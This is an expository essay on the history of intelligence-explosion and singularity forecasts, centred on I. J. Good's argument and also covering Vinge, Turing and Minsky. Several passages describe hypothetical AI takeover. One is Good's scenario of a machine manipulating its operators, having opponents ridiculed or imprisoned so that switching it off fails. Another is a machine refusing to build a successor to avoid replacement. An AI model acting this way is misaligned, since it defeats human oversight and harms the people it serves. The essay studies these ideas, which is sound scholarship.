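# Early predictions of an intelligence explosion and the development of the singularity idea

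## What an intelligence explosion and a singularity are

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of machines designs a better one, until machines far surpass human intelligence. The technological singularity is a looser term for the point at which superhuman intelligence, or some kind of runaway progress, changes human affairs in ways no one can predict. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists began to ask what would happen once machines could design machines, and both ideas grew out of that question.

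If a machine took over the design of machines from human designers, it might design a successor that was better at design than itself. That successor might do the same, and people would have no further part in the work. The British statistician I. J. Good gave this idea the form that most later writers use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after the first, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

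"Singularity" has no agreed meaning. *Models of Singularity* (2011) lists several senses, including accelerating technological change, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil among its proponents; Good's explosion; the mere appearance of a superintelligence; and a "prediction horizon" past which forecasts fail. An argument for one of these is not an argument for the others, because technology could accelerate for a century without any machine redesigning itself, and a superintelligence could appear in a world that was changing slowly.

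### Three claims

Writers on the subject often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that by a particular year machines will reach human level, meaning that they can do about everything a human mind can do. The second is that each improvement in the machines will lead to more, because the improved machines will do the improving. The third is that people living before the event cannot foresee what comes after it.

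Good made all three claims in the conclusion of his paper, where he expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, then an explosion, then a change in society beyond imagining. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made much the same claims a generation later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that progress would then bring still more intelligent entities at shorter intervals. When he answered a group of commentators in 1998, he left out the feedback loop and claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would make progress harder to understand than any in the past.

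The claims about timing, feedback and unpredictability need different kinds of support. Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. That trend helps estimate when a machine might match the brain in raw computing power, but it provides little evidence about whether such a machine could design a better one. Good based his case for feedback on the definition of a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would surpass people at it too. He offered little argument for unpredictability, asking only who he was to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

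Critics have also disputed these claims separately. Vinge noticed that in his earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. The commentators of 1998 mostly accepted that possibility but challenged his view that superhuman minds would be unknowable. One of them, the philosopher Max More, found human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote, so he doubted the feedback more than the arrival. Another, the economist Robin Hanson, argued that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he granted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson and found Hanson's view increasingly plausible.

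Hanson also objected to Vinge's timing. In a 1998 message titled *Singularity*, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI may appear eventually, given a billion years of continued technical effort, and that its world is hard to picture now. He took Vinge to be making a much stronger claim, that superhuman AI would arrive within a few decades and bring a transformation within a few years after that. Hanson thought few people endorsed this stronger claim, and agreement with the weaker one does not support any particular date.

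### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The feedback claim does not specify how fast machines improve. If x is the capability of machines and t is time, in any units, then dx/dt is the rate at which capability grows.

Suppose first that a machine twice as capable makes improvements twice as fast. Then dx/dt = x, and growth is exponential. If x starts at 1, it doubles every 0.69 units of time. It grows without limit but is finite at every date.

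Now suppose that a machine twice as capable makes improvements four times as fast. Then dx/dt = x², and growth is hyperbolic. The solution is x = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit, so x passes every finite value before t = 1. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

| Time t | x if dx/dt = x | x if dx/dt = x² |
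|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 22,026 | no solution |

Halfway to the critical date, the two curves are still close enough that slightly noisy measurements would make them hard to tell apart. Most of the hyperbolic growth comes in the last few hundredths of the time before that date.

Any power of x above 1, not just the square, gives a finite-time singularity, though a power close to 1 delays it. With dx/dt = x^1.1 the infinity comes at t = 10, and with dx/dt = x^1.01 it comes at t = 100. Sandberg (2010) reviewed mathematical models of the singularity and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. A power below 1 gives slower-than-exponential growth. If a machine twice as capable improves things only about 1.4 times as fast, so that dx/dt is the square root of x, then x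 reaches only 36 at t = 10, compared with 22,026 for the exponential. In all of these cases improvement speeds up further improvement, and it is unclear from Good's word "explosion" which of them he had in mind. Much of the later argument about the idea is about the size of that power.

An infinity in the solution means that at least one of the equation's assumptions must fail before that date, not that anything in the world becomes infinite. The American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff derived such a date, his "infinity point", in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), and remarked that infinities of this sort usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". Vinge thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion of something going infinite, which he had never intended.

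Growth can still be very fast when the infinity is removed. In the 1998 exchange, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford brought up a "resistive term", a drag that turns a singular curve into an ordinary one. If we add to dx/dt = x² a drag that stops growth at x = 100, x no longer becomes infinite, but it still reaches 10 at about t = 0.92, 50 at about t = 1.03 and 99 at about t = 1.08, after which it levels off. Somebody living through it would see a hundredfold change on nearly the original schedule. How much change to expect therefore depends on where the drag sets in, which can't be determined from the equation without the drag.

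World population is the best-known test of a hyperbola against events. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a growth curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the growth rate in the best fit was roughly proportional to the square of the population, as in the right-hand column above. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Time (1960) reported the date and added that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. The curve did well for a generation, and Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, the world had slightly more people than it predicted.

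Real population fell below the curve around 2000 because the formula didn't account for finite resources, according to *End of the world in 2026?*. By 2020 the formula predicted more than 25 billion people, over three times the true number. The same commentary shows that the date was uncertain too, because a formula with a somewhat lower power of the population and an infinity at about 2100 also fits the figures reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko examined the record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth began as a slow exponential and turned hyperbolic only around 1700, with an extrapolated infinity in 2030. A hyperbola can therefore fit some centuries of real growth quite well and still predict the next thirty years poorly.

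### Precursors

The idea that machines might overtake people is older than the computer. On June 13, 1863, *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". The letter applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier in *On the Origin of Species*, to machinery. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, treated the watch as an offshoot of the thirteenth-century clock, and described the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ. He argued that human choice did for machines what natural selection does for animals, and did it faster. People were giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to be to machines what intellect had been to humanity. He predicted that, over the ages,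 humans would come to stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans.

Butler called the outcome simply a question of time and named no year. His argument also lacks a self-improvement loop, because people improve the machines, and he wrote that the machines' reproduction would always remain in human hands. He partly retracted this a few lines later, conceding that machines already helped to make machines and might someday develop reproductive organs of their own, but he thought that day very remote. He recommended destroying every machine immediately.

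The idea of this loop appeared with the first electronic computers. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann considered automata that build other automata. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes him as saying that below a critical size each automaton can produce only simpler ones, while above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. This is very close to Good's idea, but von Neumann was speaking of complexity and of what is possible above a threshold, and he did not predict that anyone would build such automata.

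Two years later Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had founded the theory of computation, made an actual prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on the BBC discussion program *The '51 Society*. He described how machines might learn from experience. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. In the passages that Muehlhauser quotes, Turing expects machines to become dominant soon after the first one can think, but he doesn't predict when that first machine will appear. He has the machines get ahead by learning and doesn't mention them designing their successors.

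The computers of the day gave these predictions little direct support. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* notes that a program written in 1956 could prove mathematical theorems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon followed with the General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a program that could solve problems in general. Solomonoff recorded that they tried to get it to improve its own methods of operation but did not succeed. Good, who drafted his paper in 1963, described the computer as fast and accurate at routine calculation, but thought its human partner had to supply the imagination. A chess player could use one as a kind of scratch paper. If a program beat a grandmaster, he thought, it would most likely be because of an opening trap stored in its memory, and he considered that a hollow victory. A machine could already store ten million statements, more than he believed a person could learn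 in a lifetime, but it could not find the right one nearly as easily as a person could.

By Good's figures, the brain's cortex alone had about five billion neurons, working in parallel to an extent "out of all proportion to any existing computer". He therefore supposed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a vast artificial neural network. He offered no blueprint for it, and wrote that it would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

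Solomonoff, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Kurzweil later quantified the argument. The main authors and the kind of claim each made are listed below.

| Author | Year | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler | 1863 | Machines will succeed humans as the dominant race; no date, and people do the improving |
| John von Neumann | 1949 | Above a critical size, automata can build more complex automata; a possibility, with no date |
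| Alan Turing | 1951 | Machines will outstrip humans soon after they begin to think; no date for the beginning |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, an intelligence explosion, unimaginable change |
| Ray Solomonoff | 1985 | Dated milestones, and equations for machine research that feeds on itself |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Human-level machines by a date drawn from hardware trends |
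| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, then faster and less intelligible progress |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Accelerating change across many technologies, with a date for the singularity |

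## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good developed the idea of an intelligence explosion in stages between 1951 and 1965. A Cambridge mathematician, he had worked as a statistician alongside Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center. The filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men talked there about intelligent machines and automatic chess players. When Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, he referred readers to a book review, a report for IBM and an anthology chapter he had written earlier. Some of his reasons appear only in these earlier pieces.

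### Earlier versions, 1951 to 1962

In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) recommended D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* to beginners and experts alike. Hartree had left open whether machines would ever think for themselves, in the sense of handling symbols in unpredictable but useful ways. Good answered that if any future machine could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, because they lacked only a suitable program. The program would need some source of randomness, and random numbers in the machine's store would be enough. He added that a machine would probably cross the threshold from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior if it could do its own programming. He did not discuss what such a machine would do next, and he dropped the subject because it did not suit the book's matter-of-fact style.

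The idea of the explosion itself appeared eight years later in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a write-up of a lecture Good had given at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958. The lecture was mainly about the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had invented to recognize patterns without precise programming. Good was not much impressed with the results so far. Rosenblatt had withdrawn his theorems and had not yet properly reported his experiments, and Good listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions. Good still took the approach seriously, and guessed that efficient intelligent machines would join an ordinary computer to partly random networks, with the computer handling the parts of thinking that people had completely analyzed.

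Near the end of the report, Good argued that once people had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could put it to work designing a better one. At that point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

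Barrat traces the idea to Good's work on perceptrons and cites a 1996 interview in which Good said that neural networks had prompted him to write the 1965 paper. That may well explain the paper, but the 1951 remark about self-programming is older than the perceptron and has nothing to do with neural networks.

Good also expected the change to be abrupt, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came close to a "critical size". If so, people would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt. This argument is separate from the one about design, since a threshold could produce a sudden jump even if no machine ever designed another. Good offered little evidence for the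 threshold, though in 1962 he passed on a related warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments with small networks might be very misleading about large ones.

Good described the route to such a machine more fully in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology of what he called partly baked ideas. A baby, he wrote, is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who managed that could probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and then "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then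 develop "explosively", far faster than it ever had, and fields such as medicine would advance greatly every month.

This reasoning uses the time evolution took as a measure of how hard the job is for engineers. That is a doubtful guide, since Good himself had called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in 1959. He also later changed his view of which stage would be hardest. In 1965 he expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape, because he thought a baby's first grasp of objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything it learned afterward.

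Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives Good's estimate of the cost as 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Good put the cost so high because the brain has roughly ten billion cortical neurons, but he allowed that he might have overestimated, since electronic parts would work about a million times as fast as neurons.

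Good expected ultraintelligent machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing cheap robots. They would therefore have to give useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems they caused. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government. He did not explain in the chapter why machines with different owners would agree to merge.

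Good admitted that he might be wrong. There might be a ceiling on machine intelligence, leaving people with machines that could search enormous stores of information, translate languages and write uninspired poetry at great speed. In a note he suggested that this could happen because a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize, much as companies and countries can grow too large. If there was a ceiling, he thought the main hope for explosive progress was specially bred men and women, who might find a way past it. But he considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

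One of Good's fellow editors added a reply in square brackets at the end of the chapter, signed only "A. Ed." The editor warned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway on them. Human scientists might even have an advantage on such problems, because they could draw on experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had made no decisive progress in decades. This is a poor example, since a field with nothing to discover would look the same. The general objection is stronger, because an explosion in intelligence would not produce an explosion in science wherever progress depends on something other than intelligence.

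### The argument of 1965, step by step

Good stated the argument in a few sentences of the 1965 paper. Its steps are listed in order below, including one taken from his reply to a critic.

1. People can build a machine with the intelligence of an ordinary person.
2. If they can do that, they can probably build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
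4. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
5. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Chalmers later reformulated the argument with more careful premises, but most of the disputed points already appear in Good's version.

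Good spent most of the paper on how a machine might match a person, which he expected to require a better understanding of the brain or of thought. But in 1959 he had pointed out that engineers might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. The later steps of his argument do not depend on how or when anyone builds the machine.

Good's claim about doubling the cost was a reply to the British computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. On television in August 1962, Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine, which no amount of ordinary reproduction could provide. He took Bowden's remark as evidence that even highly intelligent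 people could overlook the intelligence explosion.

Good gave no reason for the factor of two. The closest he came was his earlier claim that a Newton costs only slightly more than any other baby. That is a reasonable claim about humans, since Newton presumably had much the same kind of brain as everyone else, and it suggests that a small change can separate an ordinary mind from the best human ones. But by Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine must far surpass the best human minds, and we have no example of such a mind to reason from. More neurons do not seem to be enough. Good noted that a whale has about three times as many as a person, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

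Good's argument about design was stronger. He supposed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. Better design would then cut the number of components needed by a factor of ten thousand, a far larger gain than doubling the budget could bring. These numbers were illustrations, not measurements, but they show why he thought a better designer would make such a difference.

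Good's definition compares an ultraintelligent machine with individual people, but a large community of engineers and scientists would have produced it. A machine that outdid each of them might not outdo all of them together. Good had partly answered this in the 1962 chapter, observing that human committees have to communicate by slow speech, while machines could link up and act as one.

Designing a machine also requires experiments. Good wrote that people would find the right parameters for the first machine by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment", and he expected the experiments needed to test his theory of the brain to be laborious and expensive. An ultraintelligent designer might need fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results.

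A machine that designs better than any human might still be unable to design something better than itself. The natural reply is that people, who are worse designers, built the first such machine, so a much better designer should be able to improve on it. This is plausible unless the first machine is already close to the best that anyone could build. But it supports only one more generation, and an explosion needs many, with gains that don't shrink too fast.

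Good's premises do not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although he wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. Each machine could design a better one while the gains shrink. If the first machine has a capability of 1, its successor gains another 1, and each later gain is half the one before, the generations score 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on, and never pass 3. Later writers have argued at length about whether the returns to research diminish in this way.

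The machine might also refuse to design a better one. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to be put out of a job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. That would satisfy a machine that objected to being replaced, but one that objected to being changed would still refuse.

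Barrat observes that people who quote Good's conclusion usually leave out the condition at the end. Good counted on the ultraintelligent machine to tell people how to control it, rather than expecting them to work it out themselves. Its advice would be useful only if it were already inclined to be honest, so people would need to have shaped its aims to some extent before asking. Good had said in 1959 what those aims should be, but he did not explain how to instill them either then or in 1965.

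### What the machine would be worth

Bowden had objected on grounds of cost, so Good also tried to estimate the benefit. He used as his unit the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, which C. F. Carter had put at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good thought it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

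Good estimated that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a brain, and of a whole man, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. He joked that even that might be hard to obtain without first building the machine. He hoped that by about 1980, what people and computers achieved by working closely together would encourage larger grants.

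If the project has probability p of succeeding, its expected benefit is p × 1,000,000 keynes, and its cost is a millikeynes, or 0.001 keynes. The expected benefit exceeds the cost when p is greater than one in a billion, so by these figures almost any serious attempt would be worth the money.

But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do as much harm as he hoped it would do good. If a successful machine is worth a megakeynes with probability q and otherwise does a megakeynes of damage, the expected benefit becomes p × (2q − 1) × 1,000,000 keynes, where p is the chance of success. If q is 0.51, the break-even chance of success rises from one in a billion to fifty in a billion, which is still tiny. If q is 0.5, the expected benefit is zero and no budget is worthwhile. If q is 0.49, a higher chance of success increases the expected loss. The case for building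 the machine depends almost entirely on q, which Good did not estimate.

Good mentioned the risk that the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical artificial neurons, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete.

### Why he expected a neural network

Good's preference for a neural network began with a comparison of speeds. He expected electronic parts to pulse about a million times as fast as neurons, but the cortex's five billion neurons can all work at once. A machine that did one operation at a time would therefore still be about 5,000 times too slow to match the brain operation for operation. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working simultaneously. He allowed that this might be wrong, because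 neurons are unreliable and the brain may do much of its work in duplicate, which a machine made of reliable parts would not need to do.

Good also drew an argument from how people recall words. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of why a few words are much more common than the rest required the effort of finding a word to grow roughly as the logarithm of its frequency rank. The 1,000th most common word would then take about three times as much effort to recall as the 10th. A brain that searched its words one by one would need a hundred times as much, so Good inferred that it searches in parallel. An ordinary computer with a vocabulary of 30,000 words would have to track about 450 million pairs of words that might be associated, and comparing long lists is slow.

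To connect so many units, Good suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons tuned to nearly the same frequency would count as connected. The accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of the connection, and rewarding the machine would improve the tuning.

Good wanted the machine to learn because he doubted that people could write down everything it needed to know. It would have to be fluent in ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor. People could try to give a machine the meanings of sentences by inventing a language in which all equivalent statements took the same form, but Good thought this might be logically impossible or might require an ultraintelligent machine. He thought a neural network might instead learn meanings as a child does, from reward and punishment, without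 anyone first working out what meaning is.

He also proposed a rule for how the machine would learn. Whenever a connection helped produce a successful result, it would have a small probability of becoming one step stronger. If it went unused for a certain time, it would have a small probability of becoming one step weaker. The probabilities had to be small because otherwise the connections would change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

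Good devised his "subassembly theory" to make it believable that a network could hold meanings. The theory takes up about twenty pages of the paper, while the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up four. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a single element of thought, such as a familiar word, corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active and suppress activity in the rest of the cortex. In Good's version, an assembly stays active for about half a second. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups within an assembly. They stay active after the assembly breaks up, typically for about ten seconds, leaving a trace of recent thoughts that helps determine the next one.

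His example was the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. If Aitken's brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits, the assembly for 6 does not determine the next digit by itself, because different digits follow 6 in different places. But after 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, some subassemblies of all six digits are still active, with fewer remaining active for the earlier digits. Together, these subassemblies record the digits and their order, which is enough to determine the next digit, 5.

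Good proposed that the meaning of a statement is likewise embodied in the subassemblies it leaves active. Two sentences have nearly the same meaning if they leave nearly the same set active. A memory that stored meanings would need far fewer links than one that stored exact words. If each proposition had a hundred possible wordings, associating two propositions would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between wordings, but only one link between meanings.

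The six steps of the explosion argument do not depend on the subassembly theory. Good hoped that the theory would still contribute to psychology if the first ultraintelligent machine turned out not to use a neural network. His choice of a trainable network has held up much better than his predicted dates. Barrat wrote that Good was "more right than he knew" about neural networks, which were by then in use for tasks from speech recognition to credit approval.

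### Dates and safeguards

Good gave a date or a range of dates in each of four publications. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. His guess assumed that someone would build one within a hundred years, which he thought likely. Muehlhauser found the last of the four predictions in a 1970 paper.

| Year of forecast | What Good forecast | When |
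|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989, centered on 1979 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better ones, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

The forecasts are not strictly comparable because their wording changed, but the central date moved later by about fifteen years between 1959 and 1970, more than the eleven years that passed. Good derived none of these dates from a trend or a calculation. He called the 1959 and 1962 forecasts guesses, and presented the conclusions of the 1965 paper as primarily his opinions. All four dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

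By 1970 Good was more concerned with precautions. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, Good (1970) called for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, and argued that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon justified an early start, because the effects would be so large.

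Good also considered the suggestion that people could switch the machine off. The machine might recommend well-paid older men who were not worried about losing their jobs as its operators, and could later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians. In this scenario the machine works mostly through advice that people choose to follow, so controlling the power supply would offer little protection.

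He also considered a world in which machines had taken over, people had died out and nothing was conscious. He thought such a world would be pointless and put its value at zero. He considered this preferable to many past human societies, whose value he thought was negative because most of their people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

In 1982 Good returned to the question of how to make a machine ethical. Philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, and he wondered whether people needed to solve them before building an ultraintelligent machine. He did not rule out building the machine first and then asking it for the answers. This has the same difficulty as his 1965 condition that the machine be docile, because people would have to trust the machine's advice on ethics before they knew whether its own ethics were sound.

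### Reception and change of mind

Few people took up the argument at first. Good wrote in 1965 that it was curious how seldom people made the point outside science fiction. Muehlhauser's timeline of ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe has only five main nonfiction entries between Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's 1993 essay, two of them by Good. The timeline is incomplete, and it leaves out writers who discussed only whether or when AI would arrive.

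One of the other three is by Julius Lukasiewicz, who in 1974 repeated the opening sentence of Good's paper almost word for word. Good had written that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Lukasiewicz wrote that it *may* depend on this, and added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant.

Good eventually went further than Lukasiewicz. In 1998, when he was 82, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. His longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who thinks she was probably the only person who had known about it. In it, Good quoted his sentence about the survival of man, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected "survival" should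 be replaced by "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Good's views changed less than Barrat suggests when he calls the note a U-turn. Barrat had always grouped Good with the optimists, but Good had mentioned extermination as a possible outcome in 1959 and had said in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good did not withdraw his argument for an explosion. He had changed his mind about whether people could keep control and about what rival nations would do. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines joining under the United Nations, but by 1998 he expected the rivalry between nations to let the machines take over.

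## Forecasts by the first AI researchers, and their critics

Good wrote about intelligent machines from outside the new field of artificial intelligence. In the same years, the people writing the first AI programs made their own forecasts, some of which became much better known than his. Most of the forecasts were about machines matching people. Only Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, clearly went on to describe something like an intelligence explosion, and he gave no date for it in his own writing.

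### What the founders predicted

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that there were already machines that could think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He set no date for that, but he did set one for four narrower achievements. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper attacking the field, quoted all four. Within ten years, Simon said:

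- a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a digital computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

None of these predictions requires a machine with general intelligence. A machine that became chess champion might be unable to do anything else, and the prediction about psychology depended on psychologists as much as on computers.

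Simon's other famous forecast was much broader. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960, which would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. But people could keep a comparative advantage in those jobs even if machines were able to do them, as long as the machines were worth more elsewhere. Simon's reservation was about economics, so it doesn't much weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

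In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was more definite in a 1967 book, where he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". By 1982 he was calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken" (American Heritage, 2001).

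In a September 1966 article, excerpted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, Minsky argued that to improve itself substantially, a program would need a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognize an improvement. He saw no reason why a machine could not have both. Existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but he predicted that once people had devised programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He was unsure whether people could keep control of the result. His argument resembles Good's from the year before, except that Minsky described a program rewriting itself, while Good described one machine designing the next.

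The most extreme forecast of the period was attributed to Minsky, who denied making it. In the November 1970 *Life* article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, "and a few months after that its powers will be incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and that many suggested 15 years instead. He also reported that researchers at Project MAC, MIT's computing laboratory, feared that a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one that could design a computer far more intelligent than itself, "and so on indefinitely".

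Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to distrust Darrach, who misspelled the name of the robot his article was about, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers during his visit. The three-to-eight-year date is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed. The part about self-improvement is more credible because Minsky had published a similar idea four years earlier. He later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981.

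### Extrapolating from games and theorems

The founders had some successes to extrapolate from. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned from experience and beat a former Connecticut champion. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, written by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Herbert Gelernter wrote a program that proved theorems in high-school geometry. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that reaching their goals would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

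They also had a theory of why success in games would carry over to other tasks. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck write that the early researchers believed a few great principles underlay all intelligent behavior. If so, they could find those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other problems.

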